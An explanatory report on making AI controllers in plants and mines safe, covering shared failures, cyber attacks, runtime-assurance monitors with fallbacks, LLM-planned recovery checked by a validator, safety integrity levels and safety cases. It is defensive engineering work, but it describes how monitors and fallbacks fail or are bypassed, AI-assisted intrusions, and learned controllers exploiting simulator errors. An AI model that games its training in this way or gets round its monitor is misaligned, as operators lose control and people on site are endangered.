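Answering exam questions is very different from running a reactor. LLMs learn from much of the same public text, whereas a small controller usually learns from data or a simulator for one plant. Two such controllers might share few errors, or many if both learned from the same faulty simulator. The evidence about LLMs is more relevant to plans to have one LLM check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In the design by Vyas and colleagues, a simulation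 of the plant checks the agent's proposals. If the simulation is accurate, it should catch more of the errors that LLMs share than a second LLM would.

Even if independent models are available, companies may all choose the same one, which economists and computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied it in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to Kim and colleagues' summary, they found that it can harm the firms that rely on the same algorithm. Choices that are sensible for each company can create a collective problem. Suppose ten plants can either buy one leading model that fails on 1% of days or use ten independent models that each fail on 2%. With the leading model, each plant fails half as often, and the average number of failed plants falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a day. But all ten fail together on three or four days a year,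 which would practically never happen with the independent models.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), another paper on hiring, is more reassuring. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. But a shared failure is often harder to work around in production than in hiring. Several firms that overlook a good applicant because of the same error can still fill their jobs with other people, whereas customers have nowhere else to buy a chemical if every plant that makes it fails at once.

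### What else sites can share

AI-controlled sites may share more than the model. Buying a second AI from another supplier protects against only some of the causes of failure they have in common.

| What the sites share | How one problem reaches several sites | Would a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every copy misreads the same rare condition | Yes, unless its model makes the same mistake |
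| Supplier's updates | A faulty version arrives everywhere on the same night | Yes, if its updates arrive separately |
| Training data or simulator | Several controllers learn the same wrong response | Only if it uses different data |
| Cloud service | A data centre or network connection fails | Only if it uses a different one |
| Sensors or satellite signals | Every system receives the same wrong reading | No |
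| Passwords and remote access | An intruder with one account can reach many sites | Only if it has separate accounts |

Sites can share one of these without sharing the others. For example, plants that use the AI function in Yokogawa's control system can each have their own trained controller but will share the software that runs it. A provider's decision may also be the common cause, such as suspending a model that many plants use.

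### An update and a shutdown

Two recent failures show how far shared software can spread a problem. AI caused neither of them.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a configuration update for its Windows software "as part of regular operations", according to the *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation. The update crashed computers running the software. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

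The underlying fault had existed since February. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains that one part of the software expected 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. Early versions of the update accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch did no harm. The July version looked for a specific value there, which made the software read memory it should not have.

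The fault had gone unnoticed through months of normal operation on millions of computers because none of them had met the condition that triggered it. A backup computer with the same software would have crashed along with the main one. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

A plant that automatically accepts new versions of an AI model runs a similar risk. Trying each version at one site first would catch a fault that stops the equipment within minutes. It would be less useful against a fault that slowly wears out pumps, because the damage might not show until every site had the new version.

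The shutdown at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover lasted much longer. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* reports that after a cyber attack in late August 2025, the company shut down its internal computer systems and suspended production at its main British plants in Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton. On 23 September, the company's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the pause until 1 October. Two days later, the company announced progress with invoicing, spare parts and the system it uses to sell and register vehicles.

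A carmaker that can't order parts, pay suppliers or register finished cars can't keep building cars for long, even though none of those systems controls the robots on its assembly line. Having several plants didn't help, because they depended on the same business systems. An AI that plans production across sites could become a single point of failure in the same way.

A cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), a news report republished by a Maryland security centre. The disruption then spread to the company's suppliers, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack affected 5,000 businesses. It put the cost to the UK at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land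 Rover attack*. These figures come from a model, and the Centre warned that the cost could be higher if the attack had seriously affected operational technology.

### When someone causes the failure on purpose

Redundancy calculations assume that separate failures coincide only by chance. But an attacker can disable the backup and then make the main system fail. In the 2017 Triton attack, for example, intruders got into a plant's safety system. Two channels that almost never fail together by accident may therefore offer little protection against an attacker if the same password gives access to both.

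Ransomware locks a victim's computers or data until the victim pays. Dragos (2026), a company that sells security for operational technology, counted 119 groups that used ransomware against industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 the year before. It counted 3,300 organisations hit by these groups, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. It also found intruders mapping control loops to learn which commands move which equipment. Attacks with physical effects are still rare. Waterfall, another security company, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

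Several warnings in 2026 concerned widely used industrial controllers. In August, NSA (2026) and other US agencies reported that attackers were using AI-generated programs against Siemens controllers in industries including manufacturing, energy and water. The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Switching to another manufacturer offers limited protection, because attackers target several brands. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* describes an earlier warning that first covered Rockwell Automation's products and was later extended to those of Siemens and Schneider Electric.

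Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the clearest published case of an AI-assisted attempt on control systems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used commercial AI models against several Mexican government organisations. At a water utility, one of the models identified a route from the office network towards the control systems, although the intruder seems not to have been looking for one. The attempt to get in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems. The report concluded that the models sped up the intruder's work but added no new ways of attacking industrial equipment.

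That conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, and AI models are becoming more capable. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks, one of them an industrial control system. Performance kept improving as the models received more computing power. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack on one industrial controller so that it worked on another, though they still needed considerable expertise of their own, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. If this kind of adaptation becomes easy, using a different controller at each site will protect a company less than it does now.

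### When sharing is safer

There is still a good case for sharing systems, because a large supplier can employ specialists, watch for problems around the clock and repair a fault for every customer at once, which few small sites could do alone. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, the head of one security company describes a typical small utility where a single employee looks after everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. He wants such utilities to share tools for detecting attacks. His industry would sell those tools, but the staffing problem he describes is real.

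Dragos offers some evidence that good maintenance helps. Organisations that could monitor their operational technology thoroughly contained ransomware attacks in 5 days on average, compared with an industry average of 42. Dragos sells such monitoring, though, and the companies that buy it probably spend more on other protections too.

Suppose 30 waterworks each run their own control software, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure every year. Together they should expect 1.5 failures a year. If they all move to a well-run shared service with a 0.5% annual chance of failure, the average falls to 0.15, because the service fails once in 200 years on average and all 30 waterworks fail with it. That is a tenth as many failures, so the shared service is the better choice as long as a failure does less than ten times as much harm to each waterworks when all the others are down too.

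That condition can be easy to meet if the sites don't rely on each other and can run by hand for a few days. It is harder if neighbouring waterworks normally supply each other in an emergency, or if they would all have to call the same few engineers. A large service may also attract attackers who would ignore a single small town.

Separate systems are often less independent than they look. In July 2026 an attack hit the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. Operators who buy the same equipment and leave the same weaknesses in it can all be hit by one attack, as if they shared a system, but without the specialist staff a shared system would have.

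Some functions have to be shared, such as dispatching trucks in a mine. Two dispatchers would each need to track which roads the other had reserved, and a mistake between them could send two trucks onto the same stretch. A mine is usually safer with one dispatcher and trucks that can stop on their own when they lose contact with it. The dispatcher is still a single point of failure for production, but its failure need not endanger anyone.

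## Safe states and processes that cannot simply stop

What should happen when an AI controller fails depends on the process it controls. A driverless truck that loses contact with its dispatcher can brake and wait, and a parked truck rarely harms anyone. But if an aluminium smelter loses electricity, the metal inside begins to solidify after a few hours.

In a fail-safe design, a failure leads to a safe state. On many heavy vehicles, springs apply the brakes and hydraulic pressure holds them off, so a burst hose stops the vehicle. For a reactor that gives off heat, engineers usually choose a cooling valve that springs open and a feed valve that springs shut when the power fails. A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, and is meant for systems where stopping would do harm. For example, a mine might have a second ventilation fan with its own generator. Graceful degradation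 means giving up less important functions to keep the essential ones going, as when a mine stops hauling ore but keeps its pumps and fans running.

A spring can move a valve to its safe position when power or pressure is lost, but it doesn't respond to a wrong command. If an AI controller crashes, the valves can still move to their safe positions. If the controller keeps running but sends plausible, wrong positions, the valves will move to those, and something other than the spring has to detect the error.

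### Hours for a smelter, minutes for a mine

Aluminium smelters pass a large electric current through long rows of pots, called potlines. The current separates the metal from its ore and keeps the pots hot. If the current stops, the pots cool and their contents freeze.

At 1:16 a.m. local time on 1 December 2016, a power line failed and cut off Alcoa's Portland smelter in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's *Final Report* (2017), power was available again after 3 hours and 14 minutes, but the smelter was not ready to take it until about four and a half hours after the fault. Mining Weekly's *Power outage shuts potline at Alcoa’s Portland smelter* reported that the potlines had no power for about five and a half hours, which may include the time it took to build the current back up. One of the two potlines shut down, and Alcoa warned that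 the other could become unstable.

Molten aluminium had solidified during the outage, according to Engineering News' *Victoria expects ‘positive outcome’ on Alcoa Portland talks soon*. Alcoa began restarting the lost capacity in January 2017, and Engineering News' *Portland back to full capacity* reported the smelter's recovery about ten months after the outage. Some of that delay was probably commercial, since Alcoa was also negotiating a new electricity contract and the smelter's future was already in doubt before the outage.

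The smelter normally had two supply lines, but one was out of service for maintenance that Alcoa had arranged and was due back that afternoon. A fail-operational design can lose its backup this way without anything breaking. Similarly, if engineers take the conventional controller that backs up an AI system offline for an upgrade, the plant has no fallback until they finish.

A safe state for one system can be dangerous for another that depends on it. AEMO concluded that all the protection and control schemes had operated correctly. Just after the fault, the smelter was still connected to neighbouring South Australia and drew about 480 megawatts from its grid. An automatic scheme disconnected the smelter within about 0.4 seconds. That helped protect South Australia's grid, where customers had their power back within 89 minutes, but it left the smelter with no supply.

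The same night also provides an example of graceful degradation. To keep the separated South Australian grid stable, AEMO had the supply to BHP's Olympic Dam mining site reduced from about 170 megawatts to about 100 for just over three hours. AEMO and BHP had agreed a procedure for this the year before, so nobody had to decide that night which loads the site could do without.

Underground mines can have much less time. Fans dilute methane, which can explode when it makes up between about 5% and 15% of the air. US rules for underground coal mines require people to leave the working areas when a main fan stops, and to leave the mine if ventilation does not return within 15 minutes. The limit is short because methane can build up quickly. Suppose 0.05 cubic metres of methane seep each second into a dead-end tunnel of 2,000 cubic metres. The gas would reach 5% after 2,000 seconds, or about 33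 minutes. It may reach that level sooner near the roof, because methane is lighter than air.

The safe state for an underground mine is to have nobody underground, but getting people out takes working equipment. In early 2018, a storm cut power to the Beatrix gold mine in South Africa. The hoists could not bring the miners up, and about 950 of them were stuck underground for more than a day before they all got out safely. A control system that shuts everything down after a fault would therefore be the wrong design for a mine with people in it.

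| Process | What happens if control stops | Time before serious harm | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck | It brakes and waits | Usually none is at risk once it has stopped | Brakes |
| Reactor that gives off heat | It may overheat unless the feed stops and cooling continues | Often minutes | Cooling |
| Aluminium potline | The pots cool and freeze | A few hours | Electricity |
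| Underground coal mine | Methane can build up | Everyone must leave after 15 minutes under US rules | Ventilation, hoists |
| Mine below the water table | Water rises | Depends on the inflow and the space below the workings | Pumps |

Furnaces are hard to stop for similar reasons. Glass furnaces usually run for years without a break, and operators prepare a blast furnace before pausing it so that the iron inside doesn't solidify.

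None of these failures involved AI. A potline can tolerate an AI failure if it still has electricity and a basic way to feed ore to the pots. If an AI system that adjusts the feed to save energy fails, a conventional controller could take over at a fixed feed rate and waste a little power. CISA recommends that every process with AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch. Manual control is only an option if the operators can still run the process themselves. CISA also recommends that companies add new AI failure modes, and the steps for bypassing the AI, to their existing safety procedures.

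### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers have a standard arrangement, called runtime assurance, for using a controller that they can't fully verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha called his version the Simplex architecture.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with programs that sort a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can still run the fast program first, as long as a small verified program prevents it from altering any item and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

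Engineers can check whether a plant would still be recoverable after a command, although they often cannot check whether the command is correct, because nobody knows the best position for a valve. Runtime assurance repeatedly checks for recoverability.

1. The complex controller, such as a learned controller, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the state of the process and predicts what the command would do. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), it predicts one time step ahead.
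3. A switching rule tests whether the predicted state is in the recoverable region, meaning the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the process within its limits.
4. If it is, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back when the process meets a release condition.

The recoverable region leaves out some states that break no limit, because the system can no longer avoid breaking one. A truck that needs 62 metres to stop cannot brake in time for an obstacle 50 metres ahead, even though it has not hit anything. A monitor that only checks whether the process has crossed a limit would therefore act too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, instead test whether the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

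The fallback doesn't have to stop the system. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can come to rest, while an aeroplane might fly in a safe circle. They also describe a 2016 incident in which the pilot of an American F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" here was a person, but the mechanism would work the same way with an AI.

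The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement for normal flight. According to Sha, its main control software is complex and was then new, while the secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should always fly within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

For AI, the main attraction is that engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, and don't have to do so again whenever the supplier updates the AI. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. A plant would have good reason to want it too, because a controller that triggers the fallback every day isn't much use, even if it never causes an accident.

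A runtime check can also protect equipment while a controller is learning by trial and error. Researchers often call this check a shield, because it blocks dangerous actions before the controller takes them. A controller that always trains behind a shield may learn to rely on it, so engineers can lower the controller's score each time the shield blocks an action.

### When the fallback has to take over

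Suppose a reactor must stay below 180 °C. Its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a minute, full cooling needs 4 minutes to stop the rise, and the sensor's reading is always 1 minute old. The fallback must take over at

180 − 2 × (4 + 1) = 170 °C.

When the monitor reads 170 °C, the real temperature may already be 172 °C, and it can rise another 8 °C before the cooling stops it. That leaves no margin for error, and small changes in the assumptions can move the switching point a long way.

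| Assumption | Fallback must take over at |
|---|---|
| As above | 170 °C |
| The monitor checks only once a minute | 168 °C |
| The sensor may read 3 °C too low | 167 °C |
| Deposits double the time needed to stop the rise to 8 minutes | 162 °C |
| All three changes together | 157 °C |

If the reaction works best at 165 °C, the last two rows would rule out normal production. A company could respond by cleaning the cooling surface more often or buying a faster sensor. It might also be tempted to leave the threshold at 170 °C and hope the worst case never happens.

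The monitor can also calculate the recoverable region for current conditions. If it simulates the fallback from the present state, it can allow a higher temperature when the reaction is slow. But the simulation has to finish in time, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions may become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does the slow calculations in advance. It divides the possible conditions into small ranges and works out a recoverable region for each. While the system runs, the method combines the regions that fit the current conditions and can choose among several fallback controllers. The researchers tested it on a path-following mobile robot, first in simulation and then with real hardware.

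The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when its main controller had learned by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. A safety calculation has to use the worst case, which was almost 150 times the average. A small robot has far fewer variables than a refinery, so these results give little indication of how hard the advance calculations would be for a large plant.

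The condition for returning control to the AI also needs care. If the AI regains control as soon as the reactor falls to 169.9 °C, it may push the temperature back to 170 °C, and the two controllers will keep swapping. Rapid switching can wear out valves. A plant could instead require the temperature to stay below 160 °C for ten minutes before returning control, or leave the decision to an operator.

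### Counting independent layers

Process engineers use a simple calculation, called layer of protection analysis, to estimate how often a fault will get past every protection. Suppose a fault that could overheat the reactor occurs once in 10 years. The ordinary controller fails to correct it 1 time in 10, the operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents a year is

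0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one accident in 100,000 years.

Now suppose one AI system both controls the reactor and decides when to sound the alarm. If it misreads the temperature, it won't correct the fault or warn the operator. The engineer can no longer count either protection, which leaves 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years. A company with 50 such reactors would expect an accident every 20 years instead of every 2,000, even though the safety instrumented system is as good as before. To make up for the two lost layers, the AI would have to reduce the frequency of faults from once in 10 years to once in 1,000.

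Removing all credit is right when the AI's own mistake causes the fault or hides it. It is too strict for a burst pipe that the AI detects correctly, since the AI may then respond better than a conventional controller. Engineers therefore have to do the calculation separately for each kind of fault. The cheapest improvement is often an alarm with its own thermometer and a fixed threshold. If the operator again fails only 1 time in 10, the figure improves to one accident in 10,000 years. That failure rate assumes the operator has time to respond and knows what to do.

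### Letting an LLM plan the recovery

A fallback controller can only do what engineers built it to do, which is often to shut the process down. An experienced operator might find a way to keep the plant running at lower output when a pump wears out or a valve jams. Vyas and colleagues want to give this job to their LLM agent, whose plans must pass checks by a separate program, the validator.

Their tutorial distinguishes rule-based checks from simulations. A rule-based check can quickly confirm that the valve in the plan exists and that the plant can move to the proposed mode, but it can't determine whether the plant can reach a lower temperature when the cooling valve is already fully open. For that, the validator needs a simulation, which takes longer and leaves time for fewer attempts.

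Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested the design on two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a stirred-tank reactor (*From Detection to Action*, 2026). They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

| Simulated fault | Successes with GPT-4.1-mini | Successes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tanks: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
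| Tanks: clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: deposits on the cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: worn pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With the worn pump in the tanks, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment it needed, but it often switched on the worn pump as well. The validator rejected such plans and gave the reason, but the model then found an acceptable plan in fewer than half of the runs that needed a correction. With the stuck cooling valve, it found one in none of them.

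In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the conventional fallback had to take over, even when the plant could have kept running. The table therefore shows how often the LLM solved the problem, and a failure doesn't mean an accident. Ten runs are also very few, since a model that fails 1 time in 10 would still succeed in all ten about 35% of the time. Newer and larger models would probably do better than these two.

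Runs took an average of 33 to 41 seconds for the tanks and 43 to 52 seconds for the reactor. The models answered each request within a few seconds, and most of the remaining time was spent retrieving plant information, simulating and checking. This is too slow for processes that need a response within milliseconds. The invented reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute, so it would warm by about 1.7 °C during a 52-second delay. If the fallback must take over at 170 °C, the LLM has to start planning by about 168 °C, or earlier if some runs take much longer than average.

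The tests also made the validator's job easier than it would be in practice. The plant was a simulation, so the validator's model could match it far better than a real reactor with dirty pipes and inaccurate sensors. The LLM also received a description of the fault, whereas in a real emergency, finding out what has gone wrong may be the hardest part.

The case for an LLM is strongest for faults that nobody anticipated, because engineers can write ordinary rules for the others. But Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can only test plans against faults that someone has already modelled. For a new fault, the validator may approve a plan that works in the simulation and fails in the plant. The design is more convincing for known faults in unusual combinations, provided the simulation covers how they interact.

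### Where these protections fail

Every design described so far enforces limits that people chose. If a new catalyst makes the chemicals unstable at 165 °C, a monitor that works perfectly will still let the AI heat them to 170 °C. A temperature limit also won't prevent a toxic by-product from forming at a normal temperature. Engineers have to look for such hazards again when they introduce an AI, because it may run the plant in ways that no operator has tried.

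The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If it shares a thermometer with the AI and that thermometer reads 15 °C too low, the reactor will be at 185 °C when both systems read 170 °C. A second thermometer helps, but one of the same make in the same pipe may develop the same fault.

Physical damage can also defeat the fallback. The mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the process, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model. Deposits on the cooling surface could cause a learned controller to make errors and also slow the emergency cooling, so the fallback would be weakest when the plant needs it.

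People may also switch off a protection if its threshold is so cautious that it intervenes too often. Unnecessary interventions are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now called Triton. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which have three processors that check one another. The intruders reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers and tried to add their own code. A check between the processors then failed, and the controllers shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the intruders.

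The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it set to allow reprogramming. The attackers apparently did not intend the shutdown. If their code had worked as intended, they could have disabled the protection unnoticed and then waited for a dangerous fault or caused one. A safety system that the layer calculation assumes will fail 1 time in 100 would then have failed every time.

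Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the programs that switch between them. For example, he suggests building the simple controller directly into a chip, where faults in an operating system can't affect it. A plant that runs its AI, monitor and fallback on the same computer loses much of this protection, because one intruder or one faulty update could change all of them.

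The Saudi plant could at least shut down. If a mine's operators discover that someone has tampered with its ventilation controllers, they have to keep the fans running until everyone is out, so they need a way to run the fans that doesn't depend on those controllers.

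## What evidence could show that an AI controller is safe

A monitor and a fallback controller can limit what an AI does, but a company still has to decide how far to trust each of the three. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety.

Tests, certificates and a good record can all support an assurance argument, but someone also has to explain why they apply to this plant, with its own equipment and materials, over the coming years. A test shows how a system behaved in the cases tried. A certificate records an assessor's judgement that one version of the system met certain requirements, which may leave out the hazard that matters. A good record shows that nothing went wrong under past conditions. CrowdStrike's software had a good record before its faulty update of July 2024.

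### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is one task, such as closing the feed valve when the reactor reaches 110 °C, performed by the sensor, the logic and the valve together. A function with a higher level must fail less often.

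The standard limits the probability of failure on demand for functions that a process needs no more than once a year, such as most emergency shutdowns. For functions that act more often or continuously, such as a system that keeps driverless trucks apart, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures when the process needs the function | Dangerous failures in continuous or frequent use |
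|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to one in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to one in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to one in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to one in 1 billion hours |

The reactor's safety system in the earlier calculation fails 1 time in 100, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A better logic unit would not necessarily raise the level. If the valve sticks 1 time in 50, the whole safety function can only reach SIL 1, even if the supplier sells the logic unit as suitable for SIL 3.

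Engineers can estimate how often valves and sensors fail from the records of thousands of similar ones. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody knows beforehand how often they will. IEC 61508 therefore sets out methods for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing software, rather than requiring developers to measure its failure rate. The methods become stricter at each higher safety integrity level.

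### Why learned controllers fit the standard badly

These methods depend on someone first writing down what the software should do. In conventional software, an engineer can trace the rule "close the feed valve at 110 °C" from the study that identified the hazard to a few lines of code, and from there to a test, but a learned controller has no specific lines of code for such a rule.

A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

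The report also describes how repairing one fault in a learned controller can cause another. In conventional safety software, engineers try to keep the measures against different hazards separate so that they can check each one alone. Suppose they find that a learned controller reacts too slowly to a fouled cooling surface, and add 500 simulated examples of fouling to its training data. The new training changes the same numbers that determine how the controller responds to a stuck valve. It may correct the response to fouling but make the response to the valve worse, so the engineers have to test everything again.

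The usual way of choosing software tests is much less useful for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software can check that they have tried every branch of the program. A neural network runs nearly the same calculations for every input, so a test can exercise the whole network and still reveal very little about how it will handle the next input. According to TR 5469, developers can use ordinary software methods to review the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic, but the trained model is harder to assess.

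### How much failure-free running proves

If engineers can't inspect a controller's rules, they can run it and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

If λ is 3/T, this is e^(−3), or about 0.05. A controller that failed at that rate or faster would have at most a 5% chance of getting through T hours without a failure. After a clean run, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

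λ < 3/T.

The FKDPP trial lasted 840 hours. Even if the controller made no dangerous mistakes in that time, the trial can't exclude a rate of one every 280 hours, or about 31 a year. To show a rate below one every 10 million hours, where SIL 3 begins, a single plant would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous mistake.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not establish the failure rates needed for software whose failure could kill people. One of them, by Butler and Finelli, also concluded that two apparent ways around the problem failed: extrapolating from the faults that developers found and fixed during testing, and N-version programming.

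Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by working out what a failure-free run implies about future failures. If someone starts with essentially no opinion about the failure rate, t hours without a failure give about even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. By that reasoning, 35 days of AI control without a failure give about even odds of 35 more. To expect decades of safe operation after such a short trial, someone would need strong reasons besides the trial itself. Neither paper rules out extremely reliable software, but both conclude that testing can't show such reliability in advance.

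Evidence accumulates much faster from a fleet than from a single plant. A thousand driverless trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulate 6 million truck-hours annually. One year without a dangerous failure would put the failure rate below one in 2 million truck-hours, and five years would put it below one in 10 million. A single failure in those five years would raise that upper bound to about one in 6.3 million, which is still far lower than any one plant's record could establish.

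Total driving hours can overstate the evidence, however. Suppose the 1,000 trucks work at 20 mines, each with its own dispatch computer. In a year without failures, the fleet would accumulate 6 million hours of driving but only 175,200 hours of dispatching, enough to put the rate of dispatcher failures below one in about 58,000 hours. If roads are wet 2% of the time, only 120,000 of the driving hours would be on wet roads, too few to rule out one dangerous failure in every 40,000 hours of driving in those conditions.

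Functions that act only in emergencies are easier to test, because testers can create the emergency. Showing that a shutdown function fails less than 1 time in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The slowest reactor runs in the tests by Vyas and colleagues averaged 54 seconds, so 3,000 runs of that length would take less than two days. But the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones and include the rare kinds in the right proportion.

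### What makes evidence go out of date

The 3/T rule assumes that neither the controller nor its surroundings change, and retraining is the most obvious way to break that assumption. If a supplier sends the 1,000 trucks a new model every month, each version accumulates only about 500,000 truck-hours. On its own, that supports a claim of one failure in about 167,000 hours, however long the fleet has been running. Engineers could argue that a small update preserves most of the old evidence, but they would have to show that it has little effect on driving, which a small change to the model's numbers doesn't guarantee.

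The plant can also change while the software stays the same. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the readings no longer resemble those in the training data, from concept drift, in which the right response to a given reading changes. Replacing a thermometer with one that reads slightly higher causes data drift. Concept drift can occur when a mine reaches harder ore, because a setting that ground the softer ore finely enough may leave the harder ore too coarse.

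Evidence that a controller is safe can become misleading as equipment deteriorates, even if no new faults develop. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in a million hours when the reactor's cooling surface is clean and once in 10,000 hours when it is fouled. If the surface is fouled 1% of the time, the average is one error in about 500,000 hours. If the company postpones cleaning and the surface is fouled 30% of the time, the average becomes one in about 33,000 hours. Dangerous errors are then about 15 times as frequent, although the error rates measured for clean and fouled surfaces are still accurate.

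Software can monitor for drift, but it may miss unusual combinations of inputs. Temperature and flow may each be within their normal ranges while the two together are unlike anything in the training data. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal such gaps in the training data when a system has many inputs.

Simulators can supply millions of hours of operation under conditions that would be too dangerous or expensive to create in a real plant, and they let engineers inject several faults at once. But a simulator with no equation for a violent side reaction will never produce one. Learning by trial and error can make the problem worse, because training reinforces any action that scores well, including those that only work because of an error in the simulator. TR 5469 recommends assessing the risks that a simulator's simplifications create, comparing its results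 with the real system and using physical tests to look for hazards that nobody thought to model.

### A safety case for the reactor

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They divide this main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

Suppose a learned controller sets the reactor's cooling valve, and the company wants dangerous overheating to happen no more than once in 1,000 years. The company could argue that the emergency shutdown will have to act at most once a year and will fail at most 1 time in 1,000.

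| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found the ways in which the reactor can overheat | A hazard study that includes conditions only the AI might choose | A new catalyst that is unstable at a lower temperature |
| The shutdown has to act at most once a year | Operating records, simulator tests, fixed limits on the AI's commands | Retraining, fouling, new feedstock |
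| The shutdown fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | Failure records for its valves and sensors, regular tests | A postponed test, a sticking valve |
| The AI can't disable the shutdown | A separate thermometer, logic unit, valve and password | An engineer's computer with access to both |

With records alone, the company would need three years without a shutdown to support the claim of at most one a year. To claim at most one every ten years, which would allow a shutdown system that fails 1 time in 100, it would need 30 years without one. The 35-day trial is too short to support either claim. Because a better shutdown system lets a company rely on the weaker claim, it can save decades of waiting for evidence about the AI.

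The company also has to keep checking the case after the AI takes over. If the true rate were one shutdown a year, four or more in the first year would happen only about 2% of the time, so a company that saw four would have good reason to think its claim was wrong.

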